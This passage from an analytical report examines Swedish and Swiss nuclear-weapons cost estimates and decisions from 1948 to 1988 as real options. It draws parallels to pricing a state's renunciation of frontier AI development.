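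Some of the researchers also have a stake in the methods. Mun is chief executive of Real Options Valuation, Inc., and, according to Mun (2020), has created more than a dozen software applications for decision analysis. Housel helped invent the knowledge value added method. In the destroyer report, Mun and Housel demonstrate an analysis program screen by screen, praise a real options program, and refer readers to the company's website for a training certificate. These interests make independent checks against real outcomes more important, although they don't invalidate the calculations.

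### When the goal itself is in question

The Javelin, K2 and destroyer studies all take the military goal as given. The US Army wanted an anti-tank missile, South Korea wanted a powerpack, and the US Navy wanted destroyers it could upgrade. An analyst can then compare the cost of reaching the goal in stages, by another route or with a less demanding specification. A government that has already decided to build frontier AI could use the same approach to decide how much to spend on a pilot before paying for a large cluster.

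A state that renounces the programme also gives up its goal, so it has to estimate the cost of going without the technology. The Javelin study set that cost at zero. Its option values also rise with the chance of failure, which is the wrong direction for pricing renunciation. In the three-stage AI tree, a higher chance of failure reduced the price of renouncing, eventually to zero.

The records of delays and overruns are more useful. The Javelin's full development cost 49 per cent more than planned, and the K2 powerpack's development cost 89 per cent more. If a government expected every stage of the AI programme to overrun by as much as the Javelin, its price for renouncing before the research would fall from 5.8 to 0.8, and with overruns like the K2's it would fall to zero. Two troubled programmes aren't a fair sample, but ministries have records of many others, which the states paying for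 a renunciation could ask to see.

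## Sweden's cost studies and its postponed decision on nuclear weapons, 1948 to 1970

Swedish officials spent nearly twenty years estimating what nuclear weapons would cost, and in 1968 their government promised not to build any. Unlike in the American and South Korean cases, the military goal itself was in dispute, and the government put off settling it while engineers tried to preserve the option of building the weapons.

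*Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter, 2001) reconstructs the estimates from the archives of the Swedish National Defence Research Institute (FOA), where some files were still secret. Jonter, a historian, wrote it for Sweden's nuclear inspectorate, which wanted to show international inspectors that the weapons research had ended.

FOA took up the subject eleven days after the bombing of Hiroshima. In December 1945 Gustaf Ljunggren, who ran its chemistry department, suggested reversing the American order, in which weapons had come first and civilian uses afterwards. Sweden could build reactors for energy and get plutonium, the explosive material in many nuclear weapons, as a by-product. In 1947 the government and a group of Swedish companies founded AB Atomenergi to develop civilian nuclear power, and in 1949 the company agreed to share research with FOA.

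Under Ljunggren's plan, the option would be cheap because the energy programme would pay for much of what a weapon needed. The plan also made the option dependent on the decisions of engineers and electricity companies who wanted cheap power.

### Six estimates in seventeen years

The table gives the main estimates in millions of kronor at the time.

| Study | Main assumptions | Cost | Time to first weapon |
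|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Graphite reactor; 5–10 weapons a year | 450, excluding a build-up of three to four years | Eight years or more |
| 1953 | Heavy-water reactors; 1–3 or 3–5 weapons a year | 240 plus 26 a year, or 378 plus 41 a year | First reactor in 1960, second in 1963 |
| 1955 | Heavy-water reactors that could also supply energy; 3 or 5 weapons a year | 250 plus 30 a year, or 350 plus 45 a year | Eight to ten years, perhaps two fewer in a hurry |
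| 1957–58 | Research and design, with 395 staff | 120 for 1959–65 | Prototype in 1966 |
| 1962 | 100 weapons, with aircraft, missiles or submarines to carry them | 1,115 to 1,988 | 1972, if tied to the civilian programme |
| 1965 | 100 weapons with carriers, testing and development; a reactor only for plutonium | 1,950 | Five and a half years |

The rows give cost estimates for different things, so they don't show the cost of one programme rising. The first three cover the means of making a few weapons a year, the fourth covers research, and the last two cover a complete arsenal. The 1948 figure is itself uncertain, because Jonter gives it as 450 million in one place and 50 million a year in another. These agree only if the programme was to last nine years.

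Some technical estimates changed much more than the cost estimates. In 1950 Torsten Magnusson, the head of FOA's physics department, thought a bomb needed 10 to 50 kilograms of plutonium. By 1955, after the United States had released secret data at a conference in Geneva, his estimate was 6 kilograms. Estimates of the uranium needed to start making three to five weapons a year rose from 10–40 tons in May 1953 to 100–160 tons less than a year later.

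Sweden learned part of this by waiting. FOA and AB Atomenergi had planned experiments to find out how much plutonium would sustain a chain reaction, but other countries' research, presented at a second Geneva conference in 1958, gave them the information they needed and saved Sweden the expense.

Magnusson also argued in 1955 that most of the spending would still be useful if Sweden decided against weapons, because the plants could serve the civilian programme and reactors could burn the plutonium. If he was right, starting early was less irreversible than it looked, which weakened the case for waiting.

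According to the studies, a Swedish nuclear weapon was at least eight years away in 1948 and still five and a half years away in 1965, so seventeen years of work had brought it only slightly closer.

### The two programmes of 1958

Few Swedes knew about the research until 1954, when the Supreme Commander of the armed forces, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for nuclear weapons. This was awkward for the prime minister, Tage Erlander. He favoured the weapons at first, but his Social Democratic Party was divided, as Jonter (2019) describes in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*. The party's women's federation threatened to oppose the weapons publicly.

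In February 1956 Erlander persuaded the party's board to postpone a decision until 1958. He argued that the government didn't yet know enough about the technical requirements, and that a Swedish decision to build might disrupt the disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Both were reasons to wait for information, but the postponement also spared the party a split.

By July 1958 FOA had prepared a programme for each possible answer:

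| | Weapons programme | Protection programme |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Design a Swedish weapon | Learn how to defend against other countries' weapons |
| Cost | About 120 million kronor | About 100 million kronor |
| Staff | 395 | 283 |
| Plutonium | 10 kg by 1965, for weapons | Some, but not necessarily of weapons grade |

Parliament chose the protection programme. The government argued in its bill that research hadn't advanced far enough for a final decision, although FOA had drawn up the two programmes because it thought a decision was now possible. The Liberals and the Centre Party agreed to wait. The Conservatives wanted nuclear weapons but didn't insist on deciding that year.

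The policy became known as "freedom of action". Sweden would follow world developments and continue its research, so that it would lose little time if it later chose to build nuclear weapons. This was an almost pure case of waiting to build, since no treaty yet barred Sweden from doing so.

The protection programme also cost less than the full design programme, and it kept more than two-thirds of the staff at work, many of them on problems that a weapons designer would also have to solve. Parliament could have had the full design programme for 20 million kronor more. That difference was too small to have decided the matter. The real obstacle was the signal the larger programme would have sent to the country and its neighbours.

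In December 1959 a Social Democratic committee thought the government could keep its option to build nuclear weapons fully open until at least 1963 without any research aimed directly at designing one. It thought the decision could wait until the mid-1960s, by which time it expected international events to have settled it.

### How far protection research could go

The policy of freedom of action was contradictory because it required FOA to keep a weapon within reach without working towards one. For 1960–61, FOA asked for 5.6 million kronor to collect design information, and the defence minister, Sven Andersson, refused. The government then issued a directive forbidding research meant to provide a technical and economic basis for making nuclear weapons.

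FOA had already asked AB Atomenergi to investigate how to produce weapons-grade plutonium and what it would cost. The company delivered detailed reports in 1960, and Jonter concludes that these went beyond what the directive allowed. Olof Forssberg, a defence ministry lawyer who led an official inquiry in 1987, had found that FOA always stayed within its limits. The journalist Christer Larsson had claimed that a small circle misled Parliament and ran a secret weapons programme. Jonter thinks Larsson's claim was greatly exaggerated, because Parliament had never banned all preparations and its defence committee could read the secret files.

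From 1962–63 the government no longer issued the directive. Jonter argues that this was because ministers needed the forbidden studies to keep their freedom of action but feared that Parliament would reject the studies if asked. The option survived partly because nobody had to approve it openly.

### What a hundred weapons would cost

In February 1962 a group working for the Supreme Commander reported on an arsenal of 100 tactical weapons, light enough for an aircraft to carry. It priced three versions:

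| Source of plutonium | Carriers | Cost, million kronor |
|---|---|---|
| A reactor built only for plutonium | Attack aircraft | 1,115 |
| The planned Marviken power reactor, with fuel in aluminium cases | Missiles | 1,812 |
| Marviken, with fuel in zirconium alloy cases | Attack aircraft, missiles and submarines | 1,988 |

The group changed the reactor and the carriers together, so its figures don't show how much each added to the cost. Buying the arsenal between 1965 and 1975 would take 5 per cent of the defence budget, or 2.7 per cent if the work were spread from 1964–65 to 1979–80. The group thought Sweden could afford this without significant cuts in other weapons.

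The group's estimate of the date was more discouraging. Planners had expected the first weapon in 1966, but the civilian reactors were late, and the group now expected it in 1972. Sweden could limit the delay to two or three years if it immediately ordered heavy water free of foreign inspection. (Heavy water slows the neutrons in a reactor so that the reactor can run on natural uranium.) A separate weapons programme would also have been much quicker, but it would have required the decision that the government was trying to avoid.

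The group recommended preparing in stages and deciding later. The preparations "must not pre-empt the definitive decision", though they might use the civilian programme in ways that made little economic sense. This recommendation is close to a textbook description of paying for a real option.

The engineering company ASEA had made a similar suggestion in January. In a second study, based on AB Atomenergi's archive, Jonter says ASEA advised keeping Marviken's reactor at full size and leaving room for it to run later at lower temperatures. This would have let Sweden use a power station to make plutonium for weapons, just as leaving space on a destroyer lets the US Navy add a second missile launcher. ASEA thought Marviken could produce 125 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year.

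The smaller Ågesta reactor, near Stockholm, was a poor substitute. A military working party had calculated in 1961 that the reactor could supply enough plutonium for two weapons a year, so an arsenal of 100 would have taken 50 years.

Plutonium was also turning out to be more expensive than the cheap by-product Ljunggren had described. Producing it at weapons grade requires frequent fuel changes, which interfere with power production. AB Atomenergi made eight studies of reactor choice between 1958 and 1964, and repeatedly found that a reactor built only for plutonium would be better or cheaper than one that did both jobs.

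### Cheap uranium and foreign inspectors

Until 1953 the United States mainly aimed to keep nuclear materials, knowledge and equipment from Sweden, according to Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten's *Sverige, USA och kärnenergin*, a history of nuclear relations between the two countries. From 1956 it instead sold Sweden enriched uranium and heavy water for research, on condition that Sweden didn't use them for weapons. The United States also cut its uranium prices sharply at the end of the 1950s.

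Sweden had large uranium deposits, but the ore was poor. Official investigators estimated in 1959 that Swedish uranium would cost 70 per cent more than American uranium. A majority on the responsible committee still wanted a domestic plant for self-sufficiency. AB Atomenergi finished one at Ranstad in 1965, with a planned capacity of 120 tonnes a year. The plant produced about 213 tonnes in all, less than two years' output at planned capacity.

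Other parts of the plan lost their civilian customers too. In October 1960 the head of AB Atomenergi, Harry Brynielsson, told FOA that the country had no civilian need for a heavy-water plant. At the same meeting he questioned why his company should pay the whole 60 million kronor for a reprocessing plant, which would separate plutonium from used fuel, and Magnusson doubted that the armed forces would pay it. A fuller study in 1962 put the plant's cost at 116 million kronor, plus 21 million a year to run. Swedish power companies could expect to use a shared European plant in Belgium instead.

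Sweden then lost Marviken as a potential source of weapons material. The reactor's designers chose enriched uranium over natural uranium, and it also received 180 tonnes of American heavy water. In 1965 a Swedish power company ordered the country's first commercial light-water reactor, a type that runs on enriched uranium and is less suitable for making weapons material. The following year the United States guaranteed Sweden uranium until 1996, enough to load its first six power reactors, and Sweden promised to use it only for peaceful purposes.

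Swedish researchers suspected that the Americans were selling uranium cheaply to stop a Swedish bomb. In January 1963 Jan Rydberg, a nuclear chemist, put this to Glenn Seaborg, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Seaborg denied it, then asked whether Sweden was planning to build nuclear weapons. The US National Security Council had decided in 1960 to try to prevent Sweden from building them. In 2001 Jonter left open whether the low price was a deliberate strategy, but by 2019 he wrote that the United States had cut the price to limit the spread of weapons.

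Intentionally or not, the price cut changed who would have to pay for the option. As long as civilian reactors ran on Swedish uranium and uninspected heavy water, the energy programme covered much of the cost of staying close to being able to build a weapon. Once the power companies bought American fuel, the armed forces would have to pay for their own reactor, fuel and reprocessing plant. Countries that want to restrain another state's AI programme could try something similar by selling its companies cheap computing power on condition that inspectors can see how they use it.

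### The refusal of 1966

In the March 1965 estimate, 100 weapons would cost 1,950 million kronor, down from 2,200 million two years earlier. The new figure was lower mainly because the older one had included interest and repayments. The estimated time between a decision and production also fell, from seven years to five and a half, which military planners attributed to faster progress in nuclear technology.

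The chiefs of staff saw that the civilian programme no longer took their needs into account. To have meaningful freedom of action, Sweden would have to do some of the design and construction work in advance and store raw materials such as heavy water and uranium oxide. They estimated the cost at 50 million kronor.

That was 2.6 per cent of the price of the arsenal. If the weapons would have been worth twice their cost in a more dangerous world, the net gain would have been 1,950 million. Ignoring discounting, the preparations would then have been worth buying if they raised the chance of having the weapons in time by more than 2.6 percentage points. Nobody in Sweden seems to have calculated this, and doing so would have required an estimate of the weapons' value, which no study provided.

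FOA drew up a research plan along these lines and applied for 6 million kronor. In the 1966 budget the government granted 3 million, but for general defence research instead of preparations for a weapon, and Parliament agreed. Jonter dates the practical end of the Swedish programme to this vote, two years before the treaty, because without the preparations Sweden could no longer have built a weapon at reasonable cost in a reasonable time.

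Torsten Rapp, Supreme Commander since 1961, was still trying to keep the nuclear option open in 1966. In *Swedish Decision to Cut Military Spending Causes Defense Review*, Denney (1967) told the US Secretary of State's office that Rapp had asked in May 1966 for money to cut the lead time from about seven years to four, so that the option would remain "meaningful". The parliamentary defence commission didn't act on the request.

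American reports on Rapp don't always match the Swedish files. *Swedish Military Chief Seeks Appropriation for Nuclear Weapons in Next Budget* (Hughes, 1965) relayed a report that Rapp wanted to include the cost of acquiring the weapons themselves. According to Jonter, Rapp had approved a proposal to leave the weapons out of that year's defence plan. The American informants may have been wrong, or Rapp may have made a bolder request in private.

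It is also unclear how close Sweden was to a weapon by then. Larsson claimed that in 1965 it needed only six more months. Jonter thinks the country could probably have built its first weapon within two years if the government had made it a priority. The armed forces estimated five and a half years, and Denney about seven. Jonter's estimate describes what Swedish scientists and industry might have achieved under pressure, whereas the military figure comes from a plan for 100 weapons. But FOA had used only about 0.7 kilograms of plutonium in its entire history, roughly an eighth of what Magnusson thought one weapon needed.

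Even five and a half years was too long for the option to offer any protection against some of the dangers that worried Swedes, such as a war that began within months. It might have helped if the world had slowly become more hostile, or if several neighbours had begun to arm.

### Signing away what was left

Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1968 and ratified it on 9 January 1970. The defence bill passed earlier in 1968 had stated that nuclear weapons were not in the country's interest. Sweden still had no reprocessing plant, no secure supply of uninspected heavy water, and no aircraft ready to carry a bomb.

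The treaty's three-month notice period hardly mattered for Sweden. If the country needed seven years to build a weapon, and an idle programme lost value at a yearly rate of 0.1, its retained share was about 48 per cent. At a rate of 0.5, the share was less than 3 per cent. FOA moved its staff to other work and had shut its plutonium laboratory by 1972, so the share would have kept falling.

### Why Sweden gave up

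Cost is the most obvious explanation, and by 1967 money was short. Denney reported high inflation, a worrying trade position and a defence budget about 545 million kronor below what Rapp had requested. That shortfall was more than a quarter of the price of the nuclear arsenal. Each armed service also had something to lose. The army and navy expected the air force to get most of the nuclear money, and the air force feared for its new fighter aircraft.

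But cost can't easily explain the 1966 vote. The 6 million kronor that FOA wanted was little more than a thousandth of that year's 4.8 billion defence budget. A government that wanted to keep the option could have found the money. It might still have refused on financial grounds if it feared that each small grant would lead to a larger one. The chiefs' request for 50 million suggests that this would have happened.

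Politics within the Social Democratic Party better explains the timing. In 1957 polls showed 40 per cent of Swedes in favour of nuclear weapons and 36 per cent against. By 1965 only 17 per cent were in favour and 69 per cent against. The postponement gave opponents time to organise, and Erlander's public neutrality left them free to campaign. He had begun to doubt the case for the weapons in 1957, and in 1961 he told his foreign minister, Östen Undén, that they would make Sweden more vulnerable. Jonter finds it hard to imagine the reversal without Erlander's handling of the issue.

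Besides cheap uranium, the United States supplied missile technology on which the Swedish armed forces came to depend. In 1960 it also secretly decided to be ready to help Sweden against a Soviet attack, as part of a NATO or United Nations response. Jonter found no evidence that the United States told Sweden of this decision, but Swedish commanders seem to have come to believe that American nuclear weapons protected them. If so, they had less reason to want their own, so the value of the option fell even though its cost had not changed.

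The influence of norms is harder to isolate. Undén pressed for disarmament at the United Nations, and from 1962 Alva Myrdal led Sweden's delegation to the disarmament talks in Geneva. Jonter stresses the political effort Sweden put into building international law against the spread of nuclear weapons while it was reversing its own programme. Building a bomb would have embarrassed a country with that reputation. But ministers who had already turned against the weapons also had good reason to take up disarmament, so the diplomacy may have been as much a result of the change as a cause.

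The order of events suggests that politics led to the decision and that American policy kept the decision from staying hidden. Erlander had changed his mind by 1961, before Marviken's designers chose enriched uranium and four years before a Swedish company ordered a light-water reactor. Cheap American fuel then separated the civilian programme from the military one. After that, keeping the weapons option open required funding that Parliament could see, and the government didn't want to ask for it. One country's history can't prove how much each cause contributed, and Jonter attributes the outcome to a combination of them.

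### An option seen in hindsight

The Swedish studies estimated what a programme would cost and how long it would take, but none of them valued a right to wait. Arrow, Fisher and Henry published their work on irreversible decisions only in 1974, four years after Sweden ratified the treaty. Reading "freedom of action" as a real option is therefore a later interpretation.

Real options theory fits some of the evidence well. The 1959 committee wanted to wait for international developments, and the 1962 group wanted to pay for preparations without committing the country. In 1970 the industry minister, Krister Wickman, wrote that freedom of action had required the capacity to produce uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. But the studies estimated only costs. The 1962 group called the military value of the weapons significant without giving a figure, so nobody could have applied a rule such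 as McDonald and Siegel's, which compares benefits with costs.

Prime Minister Erlander's conduct fits the theory less well. According to the National Security Archive's *INR's Nuclear Watch, 1959-1967*, he continued to delay funding decisions in the mid-1960s after he had privately decided against the weapons. American intelligence analysts expected the Social Democrats to "delay a decision as long as possible", in the words of a report quoted by the Wilson Center. By then Erlander was delaying so that he could reject the weapons without splitting his party, not to find out whether Sweden should build them.

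The 1962 group had advised Sweden to abandon its preparations if countries agreed to ban nuclear weapons, and to arm itself if they couldn't. Planners had been waiting to see which would happen, but the treaty that Sweden signed let five powers keep their weapons. Sweden did learn other things that made a bomb less valuable. By January 1967 the Social Democrats, Liberals and Centre Party all believed that the Soviet threat had declined and that the great powers wanted to keep wars limited.

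The option may also have been useful even if Sweden never built a weapon. Denney reported that Andersson, the defence minister, opposed a formal declaration against nuclear weapons and wanted to keep the possibility open, at least in theory, to press the great powers to disarm. That could work only while other governments believed Sweden might still build them, and American analysts already thought this extremely unlikely.

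Sweden therefore gave up far less by signing in 1968 than it would have in 1958, because it had already let most of the option lapse by declining to fund it. If another government had offered compensation in 1968 based on the programme's prospects in 1958, it would have paid for something Sweden no longer had.

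## Switzerland's cost estimates and its retained nuclear option, 1957 to 1988

Switzerland, neutral like Sweden, studied nuclear weapons over much the same years. It built and spent less than Sweden, but it kept a committee on the subject for more than a decade after ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The main account is *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament* by Stüssi-Lauterburg (1996), a government historian who used internal files that the Chief of the General Staff had collected.

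In February 1946 the defence minister, Karl Kobelt, secretly told a new commission on atomic energy to try to develop a Swiss bomb, according to the Swiss National Museum's *The Swiss atomic bomb*. In public he said that the government planned no nuclear armament. Little happened for ten years, until Swiss officers began to press for nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956.

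### The condition of 1958

On 29 March 1957 the Chief of the General Staff, Louis de Montmollin, held the first meeting of a secret commission on acquiring nuclear weapons. Its members included officers, the officials responsible for atomic energy, the director of a reactor company, and Rudolf Bindschedler, the foreign ministry's chief lawyer. In July 1958 the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, announced that the army needed the most effective weapons available, including nuclear ones.

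Bindschedler gave the Swedish ambassador a narrower version that October, saying that Switzerland would acquire nuclear weapons only if the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could no longer keep them to themselves. This is a condition for exercising an option, because the spread of nuclear weapons would make them worth more to Switzerland.

France tested a nuclear weapon sixteen months later, but Switzerland didn't arm. In March 1960 the new Chief of the General Staff, Jakob Annasohn, asked to seek offers from the three older nuclear powers and to propose joint trials to France and Sweden. The Federal Council refused, and ruled that nobody could make such enquiries without its permission. By 1966 the government was saying in its defence plan that only a further spread of nuclear weapons would force a decision. Later planners were waiting for West Germany to arm and the Non-Proliferation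 Treaty to fail. Meeting the 1958 condition would only have opened the question of whether to arm, and each time events came close to meeting the current condition, the government adopted a stricter one. A foreign government that took the stated condition literally would have expected a Swiss bomb programme in 1960.

Swiss voters twice declined to restrict the option. In April 1962, 65 per cent rejected a popular initiative to ban nuclear weapons. In 1963, 62 per cent rejected another that would have required a referendum before the army could acquire them. The government had objected that voters would have to decide without secret information, or the enemy would learn it too. The cabinet therefore kept the option. Switzerland also joined the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests above ground and under water, but a parliamentary spokesman said that the country could still pursue its own weapons.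 Tudda reports a Soviet complaint that this attitude showed Switzerland might turn its civilian technology to military use.

### The estimates of 1963 and 1968

In November 1963, an unsigned 58-page report set out how Switzerland could make nuclear weapons. Less than two weeks later, Eugen Studer, the General Staff's head of planning, estimated what this would cost. The Operations Section made another estimate in 1968.

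| Estimate | Route | Cost, million Swiss francs | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1963 | Enriched uranium | 720 over 35 years, including 20 for research | 21 |
| November 1963 | Plutonium | 2,100 over 27 years | 78 |
| 1968 | Enriched uranium, for 400 warheads within 15 years | 1,500 to 2,625, if spending ran for the full 15 years | 100 to 175 |

The 1968 total is two to nearly four times the 1963 figure for uranium, but it probably covers a much larger arsenal, so the difference doesn't prove that costs had risen. Stüssi-Lauterburg gives no number of weapons for the 1963 estimates, but in May 1964 the planners put their first requirement at 50 aircraft bombs.

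The lowest estimate, 720 million, was also the most speculative. Switzerland didn't have the technology to enrich uranium, and the estimate depended on centrifuges being able to do it. The research planned for the first 20 million was supposed to include finding out whether they could. The estimate also can't have covered the aircraft to carry the bombs, because the government had already asked for 871 million to buy those.

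In April 1964 Annasohn applied for the 20 million, to be spent over three years. The money would pay for a search for Swiss uranium, the work on centrifuges, and studies of weapon design and testing. Studer had just signed a paper on exploding test devices in a cavern, at a site the army could seal off for two or three kilometres around. The research would cost less than 3 per cent of the estimated total for the arsenal, about the same share as the preparations that Swedish commanders requested a year later.

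### The Mirage affair

Annasohn submitted his application on 24 April 1964. On the same day, the Federal Council asked Parliament for more money for the Mirage III S, the French fighter that Swiss officers hoped would carry nuclear bombs. Parliament had approved 871 million francs in 1961 for 100 of the fighters and other equipment.

Stüssi-Lauterburg gives the extra request as both 576 million and 567 million francs. The first figure is right. The Swiss Parliament's subsequent inquiry report, *Bericht der vom Nationalrat und vom Ständerat eingesetzten Kommissionen an die Eidgenössischen* (1964), breaks the request down into 356 million for higher costs and 220 million for inflation. The total was 66 per cent of the original credit.

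The inquiry questioned 51 people and concluded that officials had grossly neglected the costing. Several offices supplied figures, but nobody was responsible for combining them. The defence ministry had nevertheless expected much of the overrun. In October 1959 its aircraft working group estimated the price at 1,077 million. The group then cut this to 947 million, partly by taking 71 million off spare parts, and in January 1961 it removed another 175 million for buildings and 36 million for ground equipment. The inquiry accepted that buildings could go in a different budget, but said Parliament should have been told this more clearly. It found no justification for dropping the ground equipment. That same month the procurement department calculated a total of 1,125 million. The inquiry agreed with a later head of the department that the ministry had known the 871 million wouldn't be enough.

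The ministry could still have stopped on 24 July 1961, when the procurement department found that the aircraft would cost 85 million more than Parliament had approved the month before. Officials signed the contracts the next day because their option to buy ran out on 31 July. The defence minister, Paul Chaudet, didn't consult his cabinet colleagues first. The deadline led the ministry to commit itself before it had worked out the price, although an expiry date is supposed to make the holder of an option decide whether it is still worth using. By July 1963 the expected overrun was at least 200 million.

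Parliament cut the order to 57 aircraft. Annasohn and the air force commander both left their posts.

### One specialist in place of 20 million francs

The Federal Council answered the nuclear request on 5 June 1964, before the inquiry had started work. It gave the ministries about three years to prepare the papers for a decision, but it would pay for only one specialist on the General Staff.

The cabinet could have found the 20 million, which was small beside the extra 576 million for the Mirages. Stüssi-Lauterburg argues that ministers couldn't approve it at such a moment, when another 700 million seemed bound to follow. Paul Schmid, the expert who had drawn up the research plan, insisted that preliminary studies didn't commit anyone to acquiring weapons. He wanted to tell the public about them, and said that constantly having to lie went against his character. Annasohn supported him, but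 without success. In option terms, Schmid was right that research creates an option. But the same ministry had told the cabinet only that February that the Mirages would need the extra money, so ministers had little reason to trust an assurance that a bomb programme could stop after the first 20 million.

Doubts about costs matter more when valuing an option than when setting a budget. Suppose that in a more dangerous world the weapons would have been worth 1,400 million francs to Switzerland (an invented figure, since the planners never estimated one). Building them after the research would cost 700 million, leaving a gain of 700 million. Ignoring discounting, the research would be worth paying for if it raised the chance of having the weapons when they were needed by about 3 percentage points. If every cost overran by 66 per cent, the research would cost 33 million and building 1,163 million.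 The gain would fall to 237 million, and the research would have to raise the chance by 14 points.

The Mirage affair explains the timing of the refusal better than it explains the end of the programme. The Federal Council had already blocked enquiries abroad in 1960, and Bindschedler advised against them again in 1963. The Swiss National Museum says that Switzerland also lacked uranium, technology and qualified scientists. Stüssi-Lauterburg, however, thinks that no other small state was scientifically better prepared in 1945. That lead didn't last. On 21 January 1969, a fuel element exploded in the country's home-developed reactor at Lucens and contaminated its cavern, as Wildi describes in *Der Traum vom eigenen Reaktor*.

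### Signing without a price

In 1967 the planners tried again, proposing a working group that would grow from 15 to 52 full-time staff over five years. The new defence minister, Nello Celio, allowed two or three people, enough to preserve some freedom of action but too few to build anything.

Celio also thought it would be wrong to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty without getting something in return, so at least one minister saw the nuclear option as something to trade. The treaty did offer help with peaceful nuclear technology, and Lottaz and Iwama, in *Neutral Europe and the Creation of the Nonproliferation Regime*, note that the nuclear powers also committed themselves to work towards disarmament. But Switzerland, with its 58-page production study, was offered the same terms as countries with no nuclear expertise.

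Celio became finance minister on 1 July 1968, the day the treaty opened for signature. The following year his officials refused 1.5 million francs for developing centrifuges. Switzerland signed the treaty on 27 November 1969 and ratified it on 9 March 1977. According to the Swiss National Museum, it signed under pressure from the superpowers.

### What 68,000 francs preserved

Seven months before Switzerland signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the defence ministry set up a Working Committee for Nuclear Issues. In case the treaty broke down, the committee was to give Switzerland the knowledge of a threshold state, one that could build nuclear weapons fairly soon if it chose to. It met 27 times, about once every nine months, before it closed at the end of 1988. From 1970 to 1972 it cost 67,949.30 francs, including pay for two physicists for part of that time. Annasohn had wanted about 300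 times as much for three years of research.

So small a sum could still have been well spent if it had kept a usable capability alive. The record suggests that it didn't:

| What a programme would need | What Switzerland had |
|---|---|
| Trained engineers | The Diorit research reactor had trained specialists, but the Chief of the General Staff, Johann Jakob Vischer, accepted its closure as militarily harmless |
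| Enrichment | Vischer's preferred route, for which the finance ministry had refused the money |
| Uranium | Five and a half tons in a powder factory at Wimmis, which the committee didn't know about |
| Plutonium | About 20 kilograms, under international inspection and not of weapons grade |
| A plan | A technical study that the committee had to update from time to time |

The committee discussed several times how Switzerland might buy and store uranium, but no one mentioned that the state already had a stock. A Swiss magazine had revealed the stock and its location in 1958. The government put the stock under international control in 1981.

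The plutonium was intended for research on reactor fuel. In 2016 the Swiss cabinet said turning it into bombs would have taken a "massive technical effort", as Swissinfo's *Swiss plutonium never meant for bomb making* reports. Switzerland sent it to the United States that year. The Savannah River Site in South Carolina has mixed it with other material to make it hard to recover, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Savannah River Site completes "downblending" of Swiss plutonium* (2026).

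The plan was a study of how Switzerland could become a threshold state, which suggests that it was not one already. In 1968 the planners had allowed 15 years for a full arsenal. Even if the programme's value fell at a rate of only 0.1 a year, a state that left the treaty and needed 15 years would retain about 22 per cent of that value. A first weapon would have taken less time, but Switzerland also had no stopped programme to restart. Its civilian research institutes probably preserved more of the necessary skill than the committee did.

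The committee was more useful for watching for changes that might require action. Under its instructions from 1979, it was to ask for action in good time if politics or technology changed the situation, and it had cost only some 23,000 francs a year in the early 1970s. It received one piece of evidence in 1985, when the West German military attaché asked for copies of its studies, whose titles and authors he already knew. Swiss planners feared a German bomb more than any other event. The committee's secretary proposed exchanging the studies for German material, apparently unaware that the Federal Council had banned such contacts without its permission. Stüssi-Lauterburg infers that other countries were also preparing, at least on paper, for the treaty to collapse.

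At the end of 1985 the committee's chairman, Gérard de Loes, asked the defence minister to have the cabinet confirm that Switzerland still wanted to be a threshold state. He got little encouragement. The committee eventually voted to dissolve itself, with one abstention, and the minister Arnold Koller approved the decision on 1 November 1988.

### The Swiss and Swedish estimates compared

| | Sweden | Switzerland |
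|---|---|---|
| Who produced the estimates | A defence research institute, an atomic energy company and military working groups | Planners on the General Staff |
| What the largest estimates covered | 100 weapons and their carriers | 400 warheads, some for a missile system the army had yet to buy |
| What they left out | The value of the weapons | The value of the weapons and, in 1963, the cost of the aircraft |
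| What the cabinet refused | 6 million kronor for preparations in 1966 | 20 million francs for research in 1964 |

Swedish estimates came from several organisations with different interests. The atomic energy company wanted cheap power and objected when the military plan would have raised its costs. The engineers could also correct their figures over years of reactor work. In Switzerland, the officers who wanted the weapons also estimated their cost. The finance ministry could refuse to pay, but nobody outside the armed forces seems to have produced a rival estimate. After the Mirage affair, the officers' figures carried little weight.

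Planners in both countries also left out how other governments would react. The Americans apparently heard about the Swiss production report before it was finished, and were alarmed. Stüssi-Lauterburg thinks the Swiss work probably strengthened American efforts to get a non-proliferation treaty, because other countries might follow Switzerland's example. Switzerland's study of the option may therefore have helped bring about the treaty that ended it.

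The estimates influenced the Swiss decision more than the Swedish one, though not in the way intended. Sweden's prime minister had turned against the weapons for political and strategic reasons, and a different cost figure would probably not have changed his mind. The Swiss cabinet did not withdraw its 1958 aim before it signed the treaty. It refused one request at a time, and the size of the programme behind each request gave it a reason to refuse. The 1968 estimate of up to 175 million francs a year helped persuade Celio to reject a secret coordinating committee that May. A lower estimate might have kept the research going longer, but only if ministers had believed it.
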